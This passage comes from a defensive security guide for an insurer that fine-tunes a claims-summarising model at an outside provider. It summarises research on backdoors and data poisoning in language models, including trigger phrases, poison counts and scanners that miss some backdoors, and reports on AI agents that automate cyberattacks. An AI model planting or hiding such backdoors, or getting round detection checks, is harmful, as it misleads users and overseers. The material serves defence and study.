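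| Base model | Start from an altered copy of the public model | Download the public model independently and repeat the job |
| Final weights | Replace the adapter after training | Compare it with an adapter from a repeated job |

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as attacks. Lelle added 25 attacks labelled harmless to a clean file of 546 examples. Each began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. The adapter then labelled every test attack that began with that phrase harmless, and still labelled about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but on a model with 7 billion, five were enough for the trigger to work 58% of the time.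 Against the insurer, an attacker might use a phrase that makes the model leave every sign of fraud out of its summary.

Making a training file bigger does little to weaken the effect of poisoned documents in it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

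The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered.

The gibberish backdoor and the switch from English to German are both simple, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The researchers added the language switch by continuing the training of a partly trained model, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted that early would survive the safety training developers do before release. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to the insurer, which would deploy the adapter straight after the job.

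Someone who controls the training software doesn't need to hide anything in the insurer's file, because they can add any examples they like during the run. The low numbers matter more for people with less access, such as a labelling contractor or someone with a stolen key that gives write access to the insurer's storage.

### A base model that gives up later training data

An attacker can also tamper with a base model to steal the data that customers later fine-tune it on. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They first trained each model, as an attacker would, to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user message from its training data that began with a given word. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. When they sent the secret instruction again, the models repeated user messages from the customer's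 examples.

In the realistic version, the attacker guessed common opening words and sampled 2,000 answers for each. At best, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the customer's messages word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many messages began with it, the share reached 94.9%. The tampering didn't lower the models' scores on two general tests, so ordinary quality checks wouldn't reveal it.

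The attack depends on the training setting described above, so training only on the summaries should make it much harder to extract the claims. The attacker also needs to send prompts to the finished model. An insurer's internal tool isn't open to the public, but an intruder at the host could reach it. Trying 50 opening words requires 100,000 answers. If each answer takes a separate call, collecting them under a cap of 500 calls an hour would take more than eight days.

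This backdoor is hard to test for without knowing the secret instruction. When the instruction was an ordinary English request, a similar request recovered 26.7% of the messages, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, a gap that would look suspicious. But when the attackers used nonsense words as the instruction, the English request recovered only 6.2%, while the nonsense words recovered 35.9%.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

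In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied whether a customer could always find a backdoor with enough testing. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time stays manageable as the classifier gets larger.

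The paper's first result applies when the customer can only send inputs and see the answers. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The dishonest firm adds a digital signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check flips the classifier's decision. Without the signing key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights may notice the check but still can't find such an input.

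The second result is stronger because the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. But the proofs cover only certain networks with one hidden layer, and they depend on certain mathematical problems, some about lattices, being hard to solve. In these constructions, the firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who verifies every other step of the training could still receive a backdoored model.

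Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that ordinary further training leaves it unchanged. Further training on clean data is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor.

The first result applies fairly directly to a language model behind a host's interface. The host could run a signature check next to the model and change the answer whenever the check succeeds, and the customer would never find the trigger by sending prompts. The result applies less directly to a downloaded adapter. The insurer already has the base model and knows the adapter's shape, so the provider can't just add a layer. It would have to build the check from small corrections to the existing layers, which the paper doesn't cover. The second result doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and all or most of them are trained.

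So no test can certify every possible model as clean. But the theorem doesn't imply that the cruder backdoors in most experiments are hard to find, and an attacker who only adds 25 examples to a file isn't guaranteed to stay hidden.

### Hashes, repeated runs and reference runs

A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like the ones used in attestation. When the job ends, the provider should sign a list of hashes for the training file, the training script, the base model and the adapter. The insurer checks the training file's hash against the file it exported, and the base model's hash against the published version. The insurer should also ask for the adapter in safetensors format, which can't carry hidden code.

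The signature shows that nobody has changed the adapter since the provider signed it. But if an intruder changes the adapter before signing, the provider signs the tampered version. A dishonest provider can also list the correct training file but train on a different one.

The insurer can check what the provider did by repeating the run with the same script and data, either on its own machine or at an unrelated provider. The insurer should choose the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, because the second theorem shows what a trainer can do when free to choose the randomness. For an adapter, the seed usually sets the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the examples.

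If the two adapters have the same hash, the provider almost certainly ran the agreed job. Unfortunately, honest runs often differ. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can matter:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run, which causes tiny rounding differences that training magnifies. Getting exactly the same model from two runs usually requires the same type of GPU, the same software versions and settings that force a fixed order, and those settings can slow the job down.

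Without an exact match, the insurer can train two reference adapters of its own with different random seeds and give all three adapters the same 1,000 claims. If the summaries from the provider's adapter differ from both references' summaries much more than those differ from each other, something in the provider's run was probably different. But a hidden trigger doesn't show up in ordinary summaries. Comparing the weights may not reveal it either, because Lelle found that at 7 billion weights the random seed affected an adapter's weight statistics more than the poisoning did.

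### What 3,000 clean answers establish

Suppose the insurer tests the adapter on 3,000 randomly chosen claims and finds no bad summaries. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

At 5,000 claims a day, that bound still allows up to about five bad summaries a day. It also holds only for claims like the ones in the test. Suppose a trigger phrase appears by chance in one claim in 10 million. The chance that any of the 3,000 test claims contains it is 0.03%, so a backdoored adapter passes almost every time. The attacker then submits a claim containing the phrase, which may trigger the backdoor every time.

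The insurer therefore also needs tests that search for triggers. Lelle put many phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looked for those that changed the answers unusually often. Among 34 adapters, this method separated the poisoned from the clean perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the real trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters without false alarms. One of the method's two measures failed entirely on a different trigger made of common English words.

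Choosing phrases is difficult because backdoors spread unpredictably to related inputs. Lelle's adapters for the smaller Qwen model usually reacted to any RFC citation but rarely to similar citations of other standards. The adapters for a small Llama model reacted to almost anything that began with "per". The insurer could try policy wording, reference numbers, dates, foreign phrases and legal citations, each in front of the same few hundred claims.

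If the model can use tools, for example to send email or search a database, a tester has to compare its tool calls as well as its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model take hidden actions through its tools while the user sees the same answer as before. The insurer's summariser needs no tools, and leaving them out removes this danger.

### Backdoor scanners and their detection rates

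A scanner tries to find the trigger without knowing anything about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one that exploits how backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. It starts the model just before a user's message and generates text with 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of one often work too.

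AI News reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 claims.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that its adapter has a backdoor of this type. The scanner misses 5 in 41, so a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12%. That is a useful reduction for a scan that needs no training, but it doesn't apply to other types of backdoor.

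Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's main limits. The scanner needs the weights, so a customer can't use it on a model that the provider keeps. It works less well if the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and it may miss other types of backdoor altogether. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, a fifth as many as the insurer's model.

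A scan can be useful even if it never finds the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text close to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it found phrases such as "you are now deployed". These didn't set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

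Other scanners examine only the adapter's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculate 20 statistics for each adapter and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier correctly sorted every unseen adapter for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. But results like this may depend heavily on the model. Lelle's weight statistic scored a poisoned adapter higher than a clean one 100% of the time on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but only 65% of the time on one with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Even on the smaller model, a cut-off chosen for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

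To use such a scanner, the insurer would have to train clean and poisoned adapters on its own base model, with the same rank as its own adapter. That is a lot of work for one summariser. The phrase tests, by contrast, carried over between models without new cut-offs.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, emphasises using several defences together because detection remains difficult. How much a customer should spend on these defences also depends on how common such attacks are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. This is weak reassurance because victims might not notice a backdoor, but stolen keys and data are clearly more common. For the insurer, hashes, phrase tests and one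 scan seem proportionate. A company whose model approves payments has good reason to pay for a repeated run too.

### Testing whether the host serves the agreed model

After accepting the adapter, the insurer sends it to a host, which could serve something else. The host might use a compressed version to save money, return to an older version after a fault, or leave out the adapter by mistake. An intruder could also replace the adapter.

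Comparing single answers doesn't work, because models choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two collections of answers instead. The insurer sends the same prompts to the host and to its own copy of the model, then measures the distance between the two sets:

distance² = average similarity within set X + average similarity within set Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

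If both sets come from the same model, answers in different sets are about as similar as answers in the same set, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the insurer mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the two models probably differ.

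*One Token Is Enough* (2026), citing that work, reports that a third of the audited services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Many hosts compress models openly, so a deviation doesn't prove dishonesty.

The test has serious weaknesses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a host replaced a smaller model with a compressed version, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%. A host can also substitute the model for only some requests. With larger models, the test did no better than chance when the host swapped 20% of the answers. It can also raise false alarms, because different serving software can produce noticeably different answers from the same weights, even at a reputable host such as Together AI.

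*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive test, which ranks each of the host's answers among answers from the genuine model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test detected a compressed version of a model with 9 billion weights more often than earlier tests did, including when the host used the compressed version for only some of the answers.

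*One Token Is Enough* describes a cheaper check. When asked for a random number, each model tends to return certain numbers more often than others, and these differ between models. The insurer can therefore ask a few hundred times and compare the counts with those from its own copy. This may identify the base model, but an adapter trained on summaries might not change the counts much, so the insurer also needs to test with claims.

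The insurer should hide its tests among ordinary requests and spread them over several weeks, because a host that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model. If the insurer never received a copy of the model, it can save a few thousand answers when it accepts the service and compare later answers with those. This comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the host served the right model at the start. Attestation with an allow-list checks the software and weights on the machine directly, so it is the stronger choice for a customer that can't accept occasional substitution.

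## Detecting a compromised provider and cutting it off

Limits on data, keys and staff access reduce what an intruder at the provider can take, but somebody still has to notice the intruder and end the access. The insurer can't count on the provider to notice first. By Lin's account, Zeabur's monitoring missed the August intrusion, and the company learned of it from a report of key abuse 24 hours after the first unusual request. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that an intruder entered Rackspace's Spot service, which rents out cheap computing power, on 17 November. Rackspace found out a day later, also from a customer. Fireworks, however, discovered both of its intrusions itself.

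### Why valid credentials raise no alarm

Most alerts detect repeated wrong passwords, unknown accounts or malware. An intruder with the provider's credentials causes none of these, which is why Uber's alerts did not go off.

The same thing happened to customers of Qubole, which processes large datasets in its customers' own cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how someone used credentials from a Qubole account on Amazon's cloud between 14 and 26 October. Customers had created roles (sets of permissions) that trusted Qubole's account, so the intruder could use those roles as Qubole did. The intruder listed what each customer had, collected settings and secrets, read stored files and tested any other credentials they found.

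Sentra, a data-security firm, recognised the attack because it saw suspicious activity at several of its customers. A single customer might have mistaken the same activity for a change in Qubole's software. If the insurer sees its provider do something odd, it should ask the provider about it that day, because other customers may be asking too.

### Signals that still work

The most useful signals come from comparing the provider's activity with the job it is supposed to do. The insurer's fine-tuning job opens one folder and reads the files in it. It doesn't need to list other folders, check its permissions or open a settings file. An intruder usually does all three first, so the insurer can set an alert on any such request from the provider's identity and expect few false alarms.

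Speed is of limited help in detecting an attacking agent, because the provider's ordinary software also works faster than any person. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026) relays Google's observation that one such agent produced 27 events in 23 seconds while checking permissions on Amazon's cloud. The permission checks distinguish the agent from the provider's software.

Timing is a good signal if the job has a schedule. If the provider's program normally runs from 02:00 to 03:00, a read at 15:00 is a reason to call the provider. The insurer can also set an alert for any new network address, program name or program version in the storage log. An intruder can fake the program name, and one working from inside the provider will also have the usual network address.

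These alerts all depend on a log of individual file reads, which some cloud providers leave off by default. The insurer should check that the log is on before it writes any rules.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose the provider's program collects each day's claims from the insurer's storage. It reads 5,000 a day on average, and the daily numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500. The insurer wants an alarm when the count goes above some threshold T. If an intruder copies x extra claims in a day, then

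chance of a false alarm on a normal day = 1 − Φ((T − 5,000) / 500)

chance of missing the intruder that day = Φ((T − 5,000 − x) / 500)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from the average.

| Alarm above | False alarms a year | Missed, if the intruder takes 1,000 extra | Missed, if the intruder takes 2,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 reads | 58 | 16% | 0.1% |
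| 6,000 reads | 8 | 50% | 2% |
| 6,500 reads | One every two years | 84% | 16% |

The middle threshold seems about right for the insurer. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, checking eight a year takes four hours, compared with 29 hours at the lowest threshold. An intruder who takes 1,000 extra claims every day has a 3% chance of going unnoticed for five days at 6,000, compared with 42% at 6,500. Copying all 150,000 stored claims at once sets off the alarm at any of these thresholds. An intruder who takes 100 a day will probably never set it off, but would need more than four years to copy them all.

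A storm can double the number of claims overnight, so real claims don't follow a bell curve. A better measure is how often the program rereads a claim. If failed connections cause about 50 repeat reads a day and hardly ever more than 100, an alarm set at 200 would catch an intruder who copies 1,000 old claims, with almost no false alarms, even after a storm.

A daily count also arrives too late to stop a fast thief. At 20 kilobytes each, 150,000 claims total 3 gigabytes, which takes 24 seconds to copy at one gigabit per second. For an old archive, the insurer should either set a limit that blocks further reads or give the provider no access.

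### Decoy credentials and files

A decoy is a key or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is a warning sign. The insurer could store an extra API key on the provider's platform under a name like OPENAI_API_KEY_BACKUP. The key is real but has no permissions and no budget, and the insurer gets a message if anyone tries it.

Decoy keys suit the autumn attacks well, because the thieves searched for keys by name and tested them within 30 minutes. At Zeabur, the thief began reading customers' variables in bulk at 11:52 UTC on 27 August, and the first notice to customers went out at 08:53 the next morning. If the thief had tested a decoy as quickly as in the cases Wiz traced, its owner would have learned of the theft about 20 hours before the notice.

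The insurer should put a different decoy at each provider, so that an alarm shows which provider has the problem. It can also place a file with a name such as "claims_full_export" in a folder that no job reads, and add an invented claimant with a working email address to the data. Mail to that address would mean somebody has the file. Backup and indexing software will also open the decoy file, so the insurer has to exclude those programs from the alert.

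A decoy key that has raised no alert doesn't show that the provider is safe. If one of four stored keys is a decoy, a thief who tests only one key has a one-in-four chance of picking it. Careful thieves can also recognise some ready-made decoys, because certain cloud keys reveal the account that issued them.

Amazon runs decoys on a much larger scale. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's sensors captured records from attackers' ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, those sensors imitated the interfaces of popular language models. The agents, apparently mistaking the decoys for usable models, sent them requests containing details of their own campaigns.

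### Unexpected model usage

The thieves' first test calls could have given the companies whose keys Wiz traced at least four days' warning. If the insurer uses only one small model, a request for any other model is a clear sign of theft, even if it fails. An alert on the number of calls would have missed the thieves' tests and the low-volume checks that followed.

In the first case, Read and McCarthy describe a second warning. A few hours before the mass use, the thieves tested many companies' models with one call each, from dozens of addresses. An alert on those calls would have left time to cancel the key.

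### What Wiz saw in November

In their report of 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati describe about a dozen campaigns by attackers who rely on agents such as ARTEX. Vendors had disclosed another twenty related incidents in the roughly three weeks since Wiz published its October list. These are Wiz's own observations, and Wiz sells products that detect such attacks.

The agents Wiz observed hide their origin well, but they hide little else. In the campaign Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester, almost every request came from a different home or business internet connection, and a single target received requests from more than 220 addresses. A block list is useless against this, but a rule that accepts the provider's key only from the provider's own addresses would reject all of them.

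The same agents guess passwords in bulk, open test accounts and try every page they can find. They label their work with words such as "pentest" and "recon" in program names and with a counter that goes up with each task. The insurer can search its logs for these words in a few minutes. It shouldn't rely on them for long, because an operator can tell the agent to choose other names.

Disconnecting a provider may not remove an intruder who has another way in. In one successful intrusion in that campaign, the operator used stolen credentials to read private code, then moved from the company's automated build system into its cloud and copied the secrets there. In parallel, the operator used a stolen token from a running application to take over the machines that ran the company's programs. If the company had closed only the first route, the operator would still have had access through the second.

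The best timings come from other investigators. @IT reports Google's figures for a campaign that Wiz also investigated and that overlaps with Storm-0940. The attackers usually took about four hours to go from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case reported by Microsoft in which an agent went from searching public code for secrets to stealing data in five minutes.

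Customers are much slower than this. Organisations in a Palo Alto Networks survey took 2.5 days on average to cancel or replace stolen developer credentials, 15 times as long as the four hours, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026). That response would have been soon enough to prevent the mass use of the keys Wiz traced, but far too late to protect files.

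The insurer should therefore let a decoy alarm disable the provider's access automatically. Volume alarms are wrong more often, so a person should review them and be able to cut the provider off without waiting for a manager. The insurer should also sign a contract with an incident-response firm in advance, because requests to Wiz's incident-response team have tripled.

### Disconnecting in order

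The insurer doesn't need proof of a breach to start disconnecting the provider. A mistaken disconnection delays some summaries, and Notion's early disconnection shows that it can be sensible to act on news that still sounds harmless.

1. **Preserve the logs.** The insurer copies its storage, sign-in and key-service logs to an account that the provider can't reach. It should start the copy and go straight to the next step, because a thief may still be reading files. It should also ask the provider to keep its own logs. Northflank gave customers with free accounts access to their audit logs only on 31 October, the day after it announced its breach, according to Menow's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation*.
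2. **Revoke the provider's access.** The insurer disables the provider's identities and removes any role that trusts the provider's account. It also has to end open sessions. A temporary credential on Amazon's cloud can last up to 12 hours, and removing the role's trust doesn't cancel one that somebody already holds. Disabling an identity is better than deleting it, because investigators may need its settings.
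3. **Rotate stored secrets, starting with those that open the most.** Keys that can create other keys come first, then database passwords and credentials that can publish software, then keys that only cost money. The insurer shouldn't put the replacements on the breached platform, where the intruder could read them too.
4. **Stop the data flows.** Cutting the provider's access doesn't stop the insurer's own systems from sending it claims. Somebody has to turn off uploads, batch jobs and copied logs, and hold new claims in a queue.
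5. **Switch to the fallback.** This may be a second host, the insurer's own machine or adjusters who read the claims themselves.
6. **Search for later use of the exposed secrets.** The search should cover every service that the old keys opened, from well before the date the provider gives until the moment each key stopped working. It should include new accounts, new keys and changed permissions, since those survive rotation.
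7. **Demand an account of the affected data.** The insurer asks for a list of files by identifier, the times when somebody read them, the machines that held copies and the date of the next update.

The third step usually takes longest. In January 2023 CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, disclosed that attackers had breached it the month before. Britain's Ministry of Justice (2023) found that some of the accounts it had created for CircleCI could read every secret in their part of its platform, and that teams had shared accounts between projects. It couldn't tell which secrets were safe, so it decided to replace every secret used in the cluster. With an inventory and one identity per provider, it would have had far fewer secrets to replace.

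Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has published a timeline of its clean-up after an attack through poisoned software packages. By 19:33 on 16 May, it had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew were affected. It replaced the last credential that might have been exposed at 23:23 the next day, almost 28 hours later. The company found the root cause 21 hours into that period, so it was right to start before it knew the cause.

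### Why deleting a record leaves the key working

The company that issued an API key checks each request against its own list of valid keys. It doesn't know how many copies of a key exist or where they are. If the insurer deletes a chat, file or environment variable that contains the key, the list doesn't change. The thief's copy still works until the issuer revokes the key.

Customers cleaning up after a breach often leave the old keys working. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not remove the risk, and told them to replace their secrets first. A customer who deletes the account first also loses the list of what was in it. Changing the value stored at the host doesn't cancel the old key either, as Menow points out. GitGuardian (2026), a firm that scans for leaked secrets, advises replacing each secret at its issuer before updating the platform.

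Some credentials are not on any list. Many applications give a user a signed token at login and later check only its signature and expiry date. The signing key may be in an environment variable, as at Zeabur. A thief with this key can make valid tokens for any user, so changing users' passwords does not stop the thief. The owner has to replace the key, which logs everybody out.

### Northflank and Zeabur

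Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, gave its customers unusually clear instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that an alert from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and engineers reviewed it a minute later and made a first repair to the network rules at 12:02. By 13:58, according to the times in Cornelißen's *Northflank* (2026), Northflank had told customers on its status page: "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted. Disable/rotate all keys."

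Northflank hadn't said how the attackers got in or how many customers they reached, and the investigation was still open on 4 November. Some customers probably replaced keys that nobody had taken, but that does much less harm than a notice that covers too little. Zeabur's first notice in August left out part of the damage, and a customer who trusted it would have left stolen keys working for another eight hours, until the second notice came.

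A major outage on Northflank's platform, which lasted until about midnight UTC, made it harder for customers to carry out its instruction. Other providers have deliberately interrupted their customers' service. Railway suspended deployments while it investigated, which in effect froze customers' websites and applications, according to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*. A provider can be right to do this, but its customers need another place to host their applications.

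Zeabur's customers had to leave permanently because the company announced, within a week of its October breach, that it would close. Some services would end from 1 December, and all servers would shut down by 31 December. Zeabur promised help with moving, but Cybernews counted only seven employees on Zeabur's website, or one for about every 46,000 affected accounts. Rackspace Spot gave its customers even less time to move out, until 8 December, three weeks after the break-in.

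A fallback that hasn't been set up and tested is of little use on such a schedule. The insurer needs its own copy of the adapter, the exact version of the base model, the prompt text and the settings. It also needs an account at a second host that doesn't depend on the first host's cloud or share its keys. Twice a year, the insurer should load the adapter there, run 200 claims and compare the summaries with the usual ones. It can tolerate a slow start because its model clears a day's queue in only about 21 minutes. A customer that can't download its tuned model from its provider has to keep the training file and test how long retraining takes.

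The exit test should also cover getting data back. Zeabur's *Security Practices* gave customers seven days to export their data after an account ended, so a customer that closed its account before planning the move had to plan it and export the data in that time. If the provider is shutting down, the insurer should get a signed list of deleted files before the provider's staff leave.

### Who has to report, and when

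The provider and the customer have separate duties, and the customer's deadline can pass before the provider has finished investigating.

| Rule | The provider | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Tells the customer without undue delay | Tells the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely; tells the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
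| NIS2, for significant incidents at organisations it covers | Early warning to the authorities within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | The same, if NIS2 covers the customer too |
| DORA, for major incidents at financial firms | Helps the customer, as the contract requires | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; second report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the second |
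| California | Tells the owner of the data immediately after discovering the breach | Tells residents within 30 days; tells the attorney general within 15 days after that, if more than 500 residents are affected |

California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026 and is among the shorter ones. Other states allow 45 or 60 days, or only require notice without unreasonable delay, which leaves room for long waits. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Web Hosting Hub says it learned of an intrusion in its help centre on 29 October 2025. The letter is dated 6 April 2026, 159 days later, though the company says no financial or sensitive personal data was involved.

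Under the GDPR, European regulators generally treat a customer as aware of a breach once its provider has told it, and the customer then has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The insurer's 72 hours can start earlier if its own alarm makes it reasonably certain that someone has taken personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to notify to high-risk breaches, so a customer should check which rules apply.

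A weekend can leave little working time to meet these limits. Suppose an EU insurer's host tells it at 17:00 on a Friday about an incident that turns out to be major. The 24 hours for the DORA notice end on Saturday, but DORA's detailed rules let most insurers file by noon on the next working day, in this case Monday. Banks and some other firms don't get that extension. The GDPR notice is due by 17:00 on Monday. Under both rules, the insurer can report what it knows at first and add the rest later.

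### A timed exercise

An overall response time doesn't show which stage was slow. Инк describes an attack in September on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers warn organisations about flaws in their systems. The team detected the intruders after 19 minutes but needed 19 hours to prepare its first response and nine more to contain the attack, so faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes of the roughly 28 hours.

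The insurer should therefore time each stage. A colleague outside the response team takes a spare credential with the same permissions as the provider's and reads the decoy file at an hour that nobody has announced. The person who usually holds the administrator's password should be off duty. No standard sets pass marks for this, but the attacks of 2026 and the legal deadlines suggest some:

| Stage | Time from the first read | What counts as a pass |
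|---|---|---|
| Somebody answers the alarm | 10 minutes | The time on the reply |
| The provider's access ends | 30 minutes | The old credential and an open session both fail |
| The keys that open the most are new | 4 hours | Each issuer rejects the old key |
| The fallback is working | 8 hours | 200 acceptable summaries |
| All other stored secrets are new | 24 hours | Every entry in the inventory has a test result |
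| Draft notices are ready | 24 hours | They separate known facts from open questions |

The 30 minutes are based on how soon thieves tested stolen keys, and the four hours on Google's figure for how long intruders usually take to gain deep access. A small company may fail most of these the first time. It should first fix whatever delayed cutting off the provider's access, because everything else is easier once the intruder is out. About once a year, the insurer should also cut off the real provider during a quiet hour, since testing with the spare credential won't reveal a forgotten upload job.

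### Reconnecting

A provider's statement that it is safe again isn't enough reason to trust it. In *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026), Zeabur said on 4 September that the affected systems were secure and that it had blocked the intruder's path and replaced the relevant internal credentials. Forty days later attackers were inside again, and some administrator tokens from 2024 still worked. Zeabur then told customers to replace all their secrets, including those they had already replaced after August.

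The insurer should reconnect only when the provider has explained how the intruder got in and outside investigators have confirmed that this route is closed. The provider should also show that every administrator credential was created after the breach, and account for each of the insurer's files, including any on development machines. The insurer should have finished searching for later use of its old keys. It should then compare the hash of the adapter at the host with that of its own copy and repeat its separation tests.

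The insurer should give the new connection less access than the old one had, starting with one folder. It should also set up a new identity and new decoys, and send invented claims for a week before any real ones. If the provider still can't explain how the intruder got in, the insurer should stay on the fallback, even if the service seems to be running well.
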